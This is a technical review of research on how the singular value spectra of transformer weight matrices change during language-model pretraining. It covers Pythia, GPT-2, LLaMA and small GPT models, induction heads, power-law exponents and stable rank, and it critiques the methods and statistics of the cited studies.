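| Matrix | Overlap with inputs at step 1,000 | Later change in overlap | Final spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | At the largest singular values | Grows considerably | Outliers at the top |
| Attention output | At the largest singular values | Mostly disappears | No clear outliers |
| MLP input | At the largest singular values | Rises sharply at the smallest singular values | Outliers at top and bottom |
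| MLP output | At the largest singular values | Appears at the smallest singular values | Outliers at top and bottom |

Outliers at the bottom are possible only in the MLP matrices, because the attention matrices are square and their Marchenko-Pastur range starts at zero.

The attention output matrix was aligned with its inputs early in training and then lost most of that alignment, which Staats and colleagues interpret as information moving to other matrices. The matrix's final spectrum would not show this history. The blocks also seem to change at different times. At the end of training, the attention output matrix in block 15 still had some overlap with its inputs, while the smallest singular values of the block's MLP output matrix had none. Block 10 had looked like this earlier in training. An average over all blocks could therefore make a series of separate changes look like one gradual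 trend.

Overlap with the inputs does not prove that a network has learned a useful skill. In the face experiment of Park and colleagues, the networks whose leading directions matched the main variation in the photographs had learned little about age. Separately, Staats and colleagues found that removing the outlying directions made the model's predictions worse, which is evidence that those directions matter.

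The clearest late change is in the value matrices. Between steps 50,000 and 143,000, the value matrix in block 20 gained strong outliers, while the attention output matrix in that block stayed close to random. Block 20 also had many more large singular values than block 2, a difference Staats and colleagues attribute to weaker training signals in the early layers. Some of the new outliers may have emerged because weight decay narrowed the range of the random singular values.

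These two checkpoints are 93,000 steps apart, about two thirds of the whole run, so much else changed between them. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters became more accurate on some tasks when the relevant terms occurred more often in the training text. This effect was largely absent from smaller models, so it is unlikely to explain outliers in a model with 410 million parameters.

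### Induction heads and the first 1,000 steps

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured when two kinds of attention head appear during training in seven Pythia models. They identified induction heads with the usual test on repeated random sequences, here 50 tokens long. The second kind, function-vector heads, carry a task inferred from examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt used prompts containing ten examples with shuffled answers. They replaced a head's output with its average output on correctly labelled examples and measured how much this helped the model predict the right answer.

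Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of them initially had high induction scores, which later declined.

By step 1,000, Pythia has induction heads, its MLP spectra are heavy-tailed, and the leading directions of every type of matrix are aligned with their inputs. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart cannot show which of these changes came first, or whether they are parts of a single event. The MLP spectra might change by step 100 and the induction heads form at step 900, or the heads might form at step 600 and the spectra change at step 900. In both cases, a researcher whose first checkpoint is from step 1,000 finds both already in place. Yin and Steinhardt's dates do not help, because they come from only eight checkpoints per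 model.

The early checkpoints in Pythia's second release can show whether a spectrum changed before step 512, but the release still has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000. Since the data and the training code are public, someone could repeat the first 2,000 steps, about 1.4 per cent of a full run, and save the weights every 50 steps.

It would also help to measure the singular values of the product of each head's query and key matrices. The early change Conjecture reported is in the MLPs, whereas induction heads depend on the attention matrices. Even the spectrum of a layer's whole query matrix could change little when one head starts to perform induction. In the model with 410 million parameters, each layer has 16 heads, and each head supplies only 64 of the query matrix's 1,024 output dimensions.

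### Steps 20,000 to 40,000

Several of Conjecture's curves change direction between steps 20,000 and 40,000. The overall size of the MLP matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared weights) rises quickly from the start, peaks in this period and then declines, although in the 1.4-billion-parameter model it mostly levels off. Since the squared weights and the squared singular values have the same sum, the MLP spectra as a whole must have grown and then shrunk. The embedding matrix and the largest activations follow a similar course.

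The QKV matrices behave less uniformly. Conjecture measured how far each had moved from its initial weights. In the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, this distance jumped in some blocks at around step 20,000 and then levelled off. In the model with 1 billion parameters, a few blocks began to move away at the same point, and their distance never levelled off.

Conjecture suspected the learning-rate schedule. Training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak, and a warm-up that ended at step 20,000 could have caused the change. A member of the Pythia team replied on the forum that the warm-up took the first 10 per cent of training and that the rate then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. On that schedule, the warm-up would have ended at step 14,300, and the learning rate would still have been at 99.6 per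 cent of its peak at step 20,000 and 91 per cent at step 40,000. This smooth decline does not explain a sudden change, though the weights could still have been responding to the earlier peak.

The 10 per cent figure comes from a forum reply, and there is some reason to doubt that it applies to these models, because the same reply gives a constant batch size of 2 million tokens, while Biderman and colleagues report batches of 4 million for three of the five models that Conjecture studied. The length of the warm-up also matters for interpreting the early changes. If it were 1 per cent of training, for example, it would end near step 1,430, shortly after the induction heads appear. The rapidly rising learning rate would then be another possible cause of any changes in the spectra during those first steps.

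A comparison in Conjecture's addendum is also evidence that the schedule is not the only cause. The models trained with and without near-duplicates in their data developed in much the same way, which suggests that the broad patterns are repeatable. But at 1.4 billion parameters, the QKV matrices changed much more sharply at step 20,000 in the model trained without near-duplicates. If the two runs had the same schedule, the difference must come from the data or from chance. Researchers can now estimate the role of chance directly by comparing versions of some small Pythia models trained with different random seeds. EleutherAI's page *pythia 160m seed1* lists the usual 154 checkpoints for each version.

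Conjecture attributes the shrinking of the MLP matrices to weight decay. On this account, the weights start too small, grow to a suitable scale, and then shrink because weight decay favours smaller values. This is plausible but untested. The comparison between model sizes is also hard to interpret, because Biderman and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.0002 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the form of weight decay commonly used with the Adam optimiser, the shrinkage per step is proportional to the learning rate, so it would be five times stronger in the smallest model. The milder decline in larger models may therefore be due to their lower learning rates rather than their size.

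Function-vector heads are another candidate, since they appear at about step 16,000. However, Conjecture saw the sudden change in the QKV histograms at around step 20,000 in all five models, including the 70-million-parameter one. Yin and Steinhardt found very low function-vector scores in that model and suspect it is too small to form such heads. The change is therefore a poor sign that these heads have formed.

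### Persistent grammatical errors

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* describes a similar coincidence in time in a different language model, which has 12 layers and was trained on 100 million words. The paper tests the model on 67 types of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence. For 24 types, the model soon began to assign higher probability to the incorrect sentences, and for nearly all of these it never recovered. The sizes of the attention matrices were almost the same in every layer until about step 4,000, then diverged over the next 2,000 steps. The paper connects this divergence with the errors, which it dates to step 5,542 on average.

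That average of 5,542 is misleading because a few very late dates pull it up. The method dates each error type to the step that best separates a low average preference from a high one, and the dates range from step 350 to step 28,000. The median is 1,250, and 18 of the 24 dates fall at or before step 2,300, well before the layers diverge. A second method dates the same errors to between steps 3,450 and 9,750, which fits the paper's account better. Whether the errors coincide with the change in the weights therefore depends on the dating method.

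The singular values show no comparable turning point. The paper defines effective rank as the number of singular values that hold 99 per cent of the energy. This would be about 592 for a random 768 by 768 matrix, and the attention matrices start at 590 to 592. Their effective rank then declines steadily to between 550 and 575 by step 30,000, in all layers and all four types of attention matrix. By this measure, the matrices remain close to random even at the end, but the count could miss a few strong directions.

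In some layers, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value spikes to between 100,000 and a million during the first 10,000 steps, then settles by step 15,000. These spikes don't necessarily reflect anything the model learned, because the smallest singular value of a random square matrix is already close to zero, and a tiny further decrease can multiply the ratio many times.

The learning rate complicates the timing here too. The paper lists a warm-up of 32,000 steps, but the run ended at step 30,800. With those settings, the learning rate was still rising when training stopped, and at step 5,000 it had reached only 16 per cent of its intended peak. The paper says the weight changes were small before step 10,000 and larger and more varied afterwards because the layers were gradually specialising. A steadily rising learning rate would also make the changes larger, whether or not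 the layers were specialising.

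## GPT-2 and LLaMA: a normalised spectrum that settles early

Most of Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show how fast a spectrum changes from one step to the next. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured this in their own training runs for *The Stability of Singular Distribution*. They found that the relative sizes of a matrix's singular values change quickly at first, then almost stop changing at about the time the loss begins to fall more slowly. They also offer a mathematical explanation, in which the settled spectrum slows further learning, but their measurements support this much less well than they support the timing.

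### Change from one step to the next

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), GPT-2 Medium (355 million), and LLaMA models with 0.5 billion and 2 billion parameters on web text from FineWeb and C4. The longest GPT-2 Small run lasted 20,400 steps and covered 10.7 billion tokens, while the LLaMA runs lasted 100,000 steps and covered about 105 billion. Most runs used AdamW, a common form of Adam with weight decay.

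For each attention and MLP matrix, they track the shares pᵢ, the singular values divided by their sum. If pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the shares before and after a training step, the spectral change in that step is

Δ = √((p₁′ − p₁)² + (p₂′ − p₂)² + …).

Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant gives a Δ of zero. If the singular values go from (4, 1, 1, 1) to (4.1, 1, 1, 1), Δ is about 0.007.

In GPT-2 Small, Δ peaked near 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. Δ then dropped to about 0.0001, and the loss began a slow decline. The MLP matrices changed less than the attention matrices, but both slowed together. The other three models followed the same pattern.

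The list of shares, treated as a vector, has a length of about 0.043 for a random 768 by 768 matrix, the size of GPT-2 Small's attention matrices. A Δ of 0.01 is therefore a change of almost a quarter of that length in a single step, and a Δ of 0.0001 is a change of about 0.2 per cent.

Small changes can add up. A thousand steps of 0.0001 in the same direction would move the list by 0.1, more than twice its own length, though steps in random directions would mostly cancel. A low Δ therefore means that the spectrum is changing slowly, but it may not have reached its final shape.

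### Cosine similarity between spectra

Zhang and colleagues compared the shape of each spectrum with its shape at the end of training, using cosine similarity. This measure multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the Euclidean lengths of both lists. A cosine of 1 means that the shares are identical. The researchers also computed the cosine between the current and final weights, treating all the entries of a matrix as one list. In all four models, the cosine for the spectra came close to 1 early on, while the cosine for the weights rose gradually. The weights kept changing after the relative sizes of the singular values had almost settled, so the later change must have been largely in the singular vectors.

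However, the two curves start at very different values. The cosine between the entries of two unrelated random 768 by 768 matrices is about zero, give or take 0.001. The cosine between two spectra can't be that low, because both are lists of non-negative numbers in descending order.

A large random square matrix and a perfectly flat spectrum show how high the cosine can be without any learning. Suppose the matrix is n by n and its entries have standard deviation s. If x is a singular value divided by s√n, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives x the density

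(1/π)√(4 − x²) for x between 0 and 2.

Mathematicians call this special case the quarter-circle law, and *Around the circular law* (2011) states it as a theorem. *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013) also gives its averages. The average of x is

(1/π) ∫₀² x√(4 − x²) dx = (1/π) × 8/3 = 8/(3π) ≈ 0.849.

The average of x² is 1, because the squared singular values have the same sum as the squared entries, about n²s². A flat spectrum is a vector of n ones, with length √n. The vector of x values also has length √n, and the dot product of the two is n × 8/(3π), so their cosine is 8/(3π), or about 0.85.

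If a 768 by 768 matrix has a heavy-tailed spectrum, with the k-th singular value proportional to 1/√k, the cosine between its spectrum and a random matrix's is still about 0.84. Yet their stable ranks differ greatly, at about 192 for the random matrix and 7 for the heavy-tailed one. A matrix could therefore go from a random spectrum to a strongly structured one while its cosine with the final spectrum rose only from 0.84 to 1.

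The cosines in these experiments approached 1, so the high baseline doesn't fully explain the early settling. But while a cosine of 0.95 between two weight matrices would mean they were nearly identical, here it is only about two thirds of the way from 0.84 to 1. Subtracting each list's average before taking the cosine would make the measure more sensitive. In the heavy-tailed example, this lowers the initial value from 0.84 to about 0.6.

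### Why growing weights slow the spectrum

Zhang and colleagues explain the settling with a theorem about a much simpler model. The model has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. Its query, key and value matrices are all d by d, and its output matrix is fixed. It learns to classify each token in a sequence by gradient descent on the full training set, with a constant learning rate η and very small random starting weights.

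The proof begins with Mirsky's inequality, which limits how far singular values can move when a matrix changes. If W becomes W′, then

√((σ₁′ − σ₁)² + (σ₂′ − σ₂)² + …) ≤ ‖W′ − W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Converting singular values into shares means dividing by their sum, which is never smaller than the norm. A gradient step changes the weights by η times the gradient, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the norm of the gradient never exceeds some constant G. If the weight norm is growing, it follows that

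Δ ≤ (1 + √d) ηG / ‖W‖.

An update of a given size changes a large matrix proportionally less than a small one, so Δ must stay below any chosen tolerance once ‖W‖ is large enough.

In the rest of the proof, Zhang and colleagues estimate when that happens. While attention is still almost uniform, the gradient of the value matrix stays above a positive constant, and they conclude that the matrix's norm grows at least linearly. The query and key matrices speed up each other's growth, so the estimate for their norms rises faster than exponentially. The estimates require that the gradient at the attention output never vanishes and that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value stays bounded. They also assume outright that every norm increases at every step.

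The inequality for Δ is sound, but the estimated timing is less certain. A large gradient does not guarantee fast growth of the norm, because a gradient at right angles to the weights mainly rotates them. The result also implies only that the spectrum must change more slowly, not that it approaches a final shape. If the norm grows linearly, the largest Δ that the inequality allows at step t is proportional to 1/t, so the total change allowed between steps 1,000 and 10,000 is as large as that between steps 100 and 1,000.

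The theorem also does not explain why the spectrum settles before the weights do. The relative change in the weights, ‖W′ − W‖/‖W‖, is at most ηG/‖W‖, so it shrinks for the same reason and at the same rate.

The assumption that norms keep growing is doubtful for ordinary training. Three of the four models in the main comparison used weight decay, which limits growth, and their spectra also settled. In Conjecture's study of Pythia, the size of the MLP matrices peaked and then declined in most of the models. *Diffract* compares 1-billion-parameter models, each trained separately to completion on between 20 billion and 4 trillion tokens. Weight norms were highest in the models trained on around 100 billion tokens.

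### From the spectrum to the loss

The idea of a bottleneck comes from a second theorem, which limits how much the loss can fall at each step after the spectrum has settled. The limit is a constant times Δ to the power p, where p is greater than 2, so a tenfold drop in Δ would cut it by more than a hundredfold.

This theorem needs the much stronger assumption that the model already gives the correct answer the highest score at every position by some minimum margin. A language model would have to predict every next token of the training text correctly, which is impossible for ordinary text because the same words can continue in many ways. When GPT-2 Small enters its slow phase with a loss near 4, it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 2 per cent.

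Even if the assumption holds, the proof derives the slow improvement from large weights, not from the settled spectrum. It shows that large weights make the gradient, and hence the improvement, small. It then rewrites 1/‖W‖ in terms of the first theorem's limit on Δ. Growing weights therefore limit both Δ and the improvement, but the actual Δ could be far below its limit without slowing the improvement any further.

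The theorem's argument for the fast phase goes in the opposite direction and is more convincing. A large spectral change requires a large update, which in gradient descent requires a large gradient. If the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough, a step along a large gradient lowers the loss substantially. However, the proof assumes, rather than derives, that the spectral change is large early in training.

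### Learning rate, weight decay and Muon

If a settled spectrum hindered learning, a training change that settled it further should make the loss fall more slowly. Zhang and colleagues report three comparisons relevant to this prediction.

| Change to training | Model | Spectral change per step | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate cut tenfold | GPT-2 Small | Drops at once | Starts falling faster again |
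| Weight decay of 0.1 instead of none | LLaMA 0.5B | Higher | Lower after about 60,000 steps |
| Muon instead of Adam | GPT-2 Small | About ten times lower | Lower |

The loss improved in all three cases, although spectral change fell in two and rose in the third. Zhang and colleagues say the learning-rate cut helped by tightening the limit η/‖W‖ on spectral change, and weight decay helped by relaxing it. Because this explanation counts both tightening and relaxing the limit as helpful, it cannot predict how a new change to training would affect the loss.

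Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They conclude from the weight-decay result that spectral change describes how singular values move, and that lower spectral change does not imply better performance. They still regard lower spectral change as a sign that the model has entered its slow phase.

The size of the training steps explains the same results without a bottleneck. The learning-rate cuts came at steps 10,200 and 15,300. An update one tenth as large changes the singular values about one tenth as much, so the immediate drop in Δ follows largely from the smaller updates. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) sets out a common explanation for the fall in loss, which compares training to following a river through a steep valley. Large steps move the weights quickly along the river but also bounce them between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high. Smaller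 steps let the weights settle near the river, and the loss falls to reflect the progress already made.

Another GPT-2 Small run fits this account. Its learning rate was constant until step 3,650 and then fell steadily until the end. During the constant stage, Δ fluctuated around a fixed level and the loss hardly improved. Once the learning rate began to fall, both Δ and the loss declined.

Weight decay, by contrast, keeps the weights smaller, so an update of a given size changes them by a larger fraction. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) describes weight decay as effectively a second learning rate. The weight norm eventually stops growing, and each update then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Spectral change should therefore be higher with weight decay, as Zhang and colleagues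 found.

According to the valley account, larger relative steps bring faster progress along the river, but the benefit shows only when the learning rate falls. In the LLaMA comparison, the run with weight decay overtook the run without it after about step 60,000, when the learning rate had dropped to about 40 per cent of its peak. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a similar crossover, where the run with weight decay starts with a higher loss and ends with a lower one, and also attributes it to larger effective steps.

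The inverse relation between weight norm and relative step size is only approximate. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), a model trained with weight decay only at the start kept smaller weights long after the decay ended. At one point, its weight norm alone would have made its relative steps 17 per cent larger than in a run without decay, but they were only 7 per cent larger because the updates had also shrunk. Multiplying all of a transformer's weights by a constant also changes what the network computes, as *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains; larger output weights, for example, make its predictions more confident. Relative step size therefore can't account for every effect of weight decay, which also changes the shape of the spectrum.

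Muon is an optimiser that evens out the singular values of each update. It keeps a running combination of recent gradients, decomposes this matrix as USVᵀ, and uses approximately UVᵀ as the update, which equalises the update's strength across all directions of the gradient matrix (*Delving into Muon and Beyond*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues measured a Δ of about 0.0001 with Muon and 0.001 with Adam, although one might expect Muon's updates to disturb the spectrum more.

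Much of this gap may come from the size of the updates. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives the typical size of an entry in Muon's update as one divided by the square root of the matrix's larger dimension, before the learning rate is applied. For a 768 by 768 matrix, this is 0.036, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for AdamW. At the learning rates used here, 0.002 for Muon and 0.0018 for AdamW, Muon's updates would be five to ten times smaller. However, some versions of Muon rescale the updates to match AdamW's, and Zhang and colleagues do not state which version they used.

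The figures for Adam also vary. GPT-2 Small settled at a Δ of about 0.0001 in the main result but about 0.001 in the comparison with Muon, a difference as large as the one between the two optimisers. Dividing Δ by the relative size of each update would show whether Muon keeps the shape of the spectrum more stable or just takes smaller steps.

### What forms during the fast phase and after it

In GPT-2 Small, the drop in Δ places the end of fast change at around step 1,000. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the result only as a stabilisation that coincides with the start of the slow phase. The loss curve also shows this turning point, and it takes much less computation than the singular values of every matrix. Neither curve is enough to date the formation of a particular circuit, a set of components that together carry out one task.

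Induction heads probably form within the same 1,000 steps. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes and sequence lengths and fitted a formula for the step at which induction heads begin to form:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C the number of tokens per sequence. Model size made no significant difference. The GPT-2 runs used sequences of 1,024 tokens and, judging from their token counts, about 512 sequences per batch, which puts the start at about step 780. For the LLaMA runs, with 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about step 500, halfway through the warm-up of the learning rate.

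These dates are rough, since Zhang and colleagues did not test for induction heads and their models differ in other ways from the models the formula is based on. Even an exact date would not link the peak in Δ to induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier findings that models learn which tokens tend to follow which before they form induction heads. The fast phase therefore probably includes several kinds of learning, which can't be told apart from a single peak in spectral change.

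New structure also appears after the fast phase. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge and colleagues (2026) tracked features, interpretable patterns in a model's internal activity. Most began to form around the same point in training, but more complex ones emerged later, as function-vector heads do in Pythia.

A measure that covers the whole spectrum can easily miss such late arrivals. Suppose the largest singular value of a random 768 by 768 matrix triples while the others stay the same. The stable rank falls from about 192 to 22, yet the cosine between the old and new spectra is 0.99. The shares change by about 0.006 in total, so if the growth takes 100 steps, it adds about 0.00006 per step to the spectrum's movement, which is below the 0.0001 level at which GPT-2 Small's spectra had supposedly settled.

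*Diffract* provides evidence that this can matter in practice. Its 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens or more had outliers and several narrow peaks in their attention spectra, instead of the power-law tail seen at 20 billion. These spectra come from single heads, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured whole attention matrices, where a change in one head affects the shares less. The longest GPT-2 run also ended at 10.7 billion tokens, before even the 20-billion-token point.

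## Small GPT models: stable rank and power-law exponent compared

Stable rank and the power-law exponent alpha both depend mainly on the largest singular values, so they reflect changes late in training that a measure of the whole spectrum can miss. They do not always move together, though. In small GPT-style models, differences in stable rank between early and late layers reversed during training, while differences in alpha persisted. The argument that alpha is informative dates from 2018 and is based mostly on networks other than transformers.

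### Heavy-tailed spectra in trained networks

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the spectra of trained networks with those of random matrices. In LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the Marchenko-Pastur law fitted most of the spectrum of one large layer, with a few clear outliers beyond it. In larger image classifiers such as AlexNet, they found that the values thinned out towards the top, with no edge between a random part and the outliers.

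Martin and Mahoney call this heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that helps a network generalise rather than memorise, and here it comes from the training process without an explicit penalty on the weights. They order spectra from a random shape, to one with a few outliers, to a heavy tail. The next stage is a pathological state in which one or a few values dominate the rest. They speculate that all large, well-optimised networks have heavy-tailed spectra.

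Their main evidence is a survey of published models. Of 24 layers from image classifiers and 82 from language-processing networks, more than 80 per cent had an alpha between 2 and 4, and nearly all the rest were below 6. The idea of a good range for alpha comes from this result. But people publish models that work, so the survey provides little information about alpha in badly trained ones.

Martin and Mahoney's experiment with a reduced version of AlexNet is more informative. As they cut the batch size from 500 to 2, the spectra of its fully connected layers gradually changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on unseen images rose. But for the same number of passes through the data, a batch size of 2 gives 250 times as many updates as a batch size of 500, so the heavy tail may partly reflect longer training. Good generalisation also doesn't require a heavy tail, since LeNet5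 classified 99.25 per cent of its test digits correctly without one.

### Fitting alpha to a finite spectrum

Martin and Mahoney fit alpha with a standard procedure that tries different cut-offs, estimates alpha from the squared singular values above each one, and keeps the cut-off with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. They warn that the procedure works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5, so estimates near the top of the 2-to-4 range are doubtful.

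Martin and Mahoney tested the procedure for fitting alpha, the power-law exponent, on random matrices with heavy-tailed entries, whose density is proportional to 1/x^(1+μ). For large matrices with μ below 4, theory gives alpha = 1 + μ/2. The fitted values agreed with this for μ below 2, deviated substantially between 2 and 4, and were unreliable above 4. Martin and Mahoney place nearly all the trained layers they surveyed in the range where μ is between 2 and 4.

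The same matrices show that a heavy tail need not come from learned structure. Their entries are independent random numbers, yet with μ = 3 the theoretical alpha is 2.5, well inside the supposedly good range. Martin and Mahoney attribute the heavy tails of trained networks to correlations between weights. Shuffling a matrix's entries would test this. If alpha stayed the same after the shuffle, a few very large weights would be enough to explain the heavy tail.

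Estimates of the power-law exponent alpha are noisier when the tail contains few singular values. If the squared singular values in the tail were k independent draws from a power law, the standard error of alpha would be about (alpha − 1)/√k, or 0.28 for alpha = 3 and k = 50. The singular values of one matrix are not independent, so the formula is only a guide, but a difference of 0.2 between two layers is hard to interpret without repeated runs.

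The cut-off can affect alpha even more. For a large square matrix of independent random entries, the formula gives an alpha of about 2.5 if the cut-off is the average squared singular value and about 4.3 if it is twice the average, though neither value reflects a real power law. Choosing the cut-off by the quality of the fit gives some protection against such misleading values, which fixing it in advance does not.

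Researchers also disagree about whether a power law is the right curve to fit. Martin and Mahoney found that a power law or truncated power law fit better than exponential and log-normal curves in every image-model layer they list. *Diffract* found that the fit worsens in the attention weights of language models. It also worsens in their MLP weights, although the MLP spectra keep a roughly power-law tail for longer. Alpha may therefore be most meaningful in small models or early in training.

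### A wave of compression through the layers

Liu (2026), in *The Spectral Lifecycle of Transformer Training*, decomposed each weight matrix every 25 training steps in models of three sizes, from 30 million to 285 million parameters. Stable rank fell first in the early layers, then in progressively later ones. For a while, the early layers were much more compressed than the late layers, but the late layers ended up with lower stable ranks.

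Alpha, by contrast, developed a lasting difference between layers. In the deeper models, alpha was highest at an intermediate depth, and this peak moved towards earlier layers as the number of layers increased. Liu concludes that rank and spectral shape carry fundamentally different information about training, and describes them with a two-timescale model.

Part of this difference follows from the definitions. Suppose a matrix has 768 singular values, and the k-th squared value is proportional to 1/√k, which corresponds to an alpha of 3. Its stable rank is about 54. If only the largest singular value doubles, the stable rank drops to 14, while alpha, fitted to the top 100 values, moves from 3.07 to 3.01. A change in one direction can therefore greatly alter stable rank while barely affecting alpha, so different trends in the two measures don't by themselves imply two separate learning processes.

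*The Stability of Singular Distribution* reports that the scaled spectrum settles early. The lasting differences in alpha fit this finding, because each layer's spectrum can settle into a different shape. The reversal in stable rank is harder to reconcile with it. Stable rank also depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so those relative sizes must still have been changing when the late layers overtook the early ones. Either the reversal happened during the early phase of fast change, or the largest values kept growing, but too slowly to show up in a measure of the whole spectrum.

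Liu presents the work as the first systematic study of singular value spectra during transformer pretraining, which is true only in a narrow sense. Conjecture's study of Pythia and the GPT-2 measurements by Boix-Adserà and colleagues both date from 2023. In 2024, Yunis and colleagues studied the singular values of several kinds of network during training, including transformer language models. Liu's study is new in combining the full spectrum of every matrix with very closely spaced checkpoints.

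If induction heads form over 300 steps, 12 of Liu's checkpoints fall within that period. Measuring induction scores at each checkpoint would therefore show whether the wave reaches a layer before, during or after its induction heads form.

### Differences between the attention matrices

According to Liu, the value and output matrices compress evenly across the layers, and the differences with depth come from the query and key matrices. Independent measurements support a difference between keys and values, but not the pattern across depth. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) finds that in the trained language model Mistral, the largest singular value is about 36 times the smallest for the key matrix and about 6 times for the value matrix. If this is the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, both matrices are 1,024 by 4,096, and a random matrix of that shape would have a ratio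 of 3. The paper's explanation is that keys only determine which tokens receive attention, whereas values must preserve any content a later layer might need, so they use many directions about equally.

The claim that the value and output matrices compress evenly is less secure. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that in finished GPT-2-style models, spectra narrow with depth most clearly in the attention output and MLP output matrices. The trend is weaker for the query, key and value matrices, but the paper treats these as a single matrix, so the lack of a trend in the value part could dilute a strong one in the query and key parts. Dilution does not explain the strong trend in the output matrices, which Liu describes as even. The two papers summarize the spectra differently, and one measures only the end of training, so each could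 be right about what it measures. Staats and colleagues also found a clear difference between the value matrices of an early and a late block in Pythia.

### GPT-2, Pythia and the scaling law

Liu checked the findings on nine models with 8 to 36 layers and up to 1 billion parameters, drawn from the custom models, GPT-2 and Pythia. OpenAI released only the final weights for GPT-2, so those models can show lasting differences in alpha but not a temporary wave. Pythia's intermediate checkpoints can show a wave if it is slow enough.

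Liu derives a scaling law from these models in which the difference in alpha across the layers grows as L^0.26, where L is the number of layers. The fit accounts for 99 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.99), but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of points. Each model has only one depth, so the three trained sizes give at most three points, and all nine models give at most nine. A line fitted to three evenly spaced points of pure noise has an R² of at least 0.99 about 6 per cent of the time, but this practically never happens with nine points.

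Even nine points would cover a narrow range. Going from 8 to 36 layers multiplies L^0.26 by only 1.48, so several other curves would fit about as well. The models also differ in width, training data and length of training, any of which could affect alpha. Training models that differ only in depth, with several random seeds each, would be a much better basis for the law.

### Layer importance and pruning

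Liu also reports that alpha predicts how important each layer is, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.84. These correlations are substantial but imprecise, since in a model with 12 layers, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

Layer depth is a confounder. Alpha varies systematically with depth, and so does importance, since removing a middle layer often harms a language model less than removing the first or last. Any quantity that varies with depth in a similar way would correlate with importance, even if it had nothing to do with learning. To rule this out, one could compare layers at the same depth across models trained with different seeds and check whether alpha still predicts importance.

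Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing parts of it, here whole layers. In seven GPT-2 and Pythia models, using spectra to choose which layers to remove beat removing the last N layers by a factor of 1.1 to 3.6. The best and worst choices differed by a factor of up to 23.7, which Liu takes as confirmation that spectral structure plays a causal role.

The pruning results don't establish this. Removing a layer removes its singular values, its singular vectors and all the computation it performs, so the damage shows that the layer matters, but not that it would matter less if its spectrum had a different alpha. Alpha could help identify important layers without being what makes them important. Removing the last N layers is also a weak baseline, because the final layers prepare the prediction. A simple rule that removes middle layers would be a stronger one.

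Testing the causal claim requires changing the spectrum while keeping as much else as possible the same. One could alter a matrix's singular values while preserving its singular vectors and overall size, then compare the damage with the damage from random changes of equal size. *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* comes closer to such a test by intervening during training. In the attention output and MLP output matrices, the largest singular value grows rapidly relative to the rest early in training. The paper reports that this slows learning and that a small, targeted change to training reduces the problem. Muon also suppresses this growth, but it changes the whole update, so its benefits can't all be attributed to the spectrum.

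A rapidly growing top singular value lowers stable rank. On this account, the drop in these matrices is a sign of an obstacle to learning rather than of new structure, which is how compression is usually interpreted. Some of the compression Liu observed could have the same cause.

### Using alpha to stop training

If alpha tracked the progress of learning, developers could use it to decide when to stop training. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a rule, which needs no held-out data. The paper cites earlier work that links heavy-tailed spectra to grokking and to a later collapse of generalisation. Its own experiments use three small models that translate English into Chinese, each trained for 205 epochs (passes through the data).

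They first compared the query, key and value matrices of all attention layers in two of the models, at six sampled epochs per run. The value matrix in the first layer that processes the English text had the smoothest alpha, so they measured it at more epochs (1 to 55, 100 to 105, 150 to 155 and 200 to 205). They prove that, in a single attention layer with fixed query and key matrices, the loss is a convex function of the value matrix. This helps explain why training is steady, but not why a heavy tail forms. Since Liu found the depth pattern mainly in the queries and keys, one early value matrix may also not represent the rest of a model.

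He and colleagues divide training into three phases. For about the first 25 epochs, alpha is high and erratic. It then settles near 2.5, and later the heavy tail weakens as performance levels off. In the largest model, the second phase ends somewhere between epochs 55 and 100, where they took no measurements. The loss curves also fall quickly, then more slowly, then become nearly flat at similar times, so it is unclear what alpha adds to them.

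The stopping rule fixes the cut-off at 0.1 and counts the n squared singular values above it. If d is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between these values and the fitted power law, training should stop when

2/√n − d

is largest. He and colleagues classify the spectrum as heavy-tailed whenever d is at most 2/√n.

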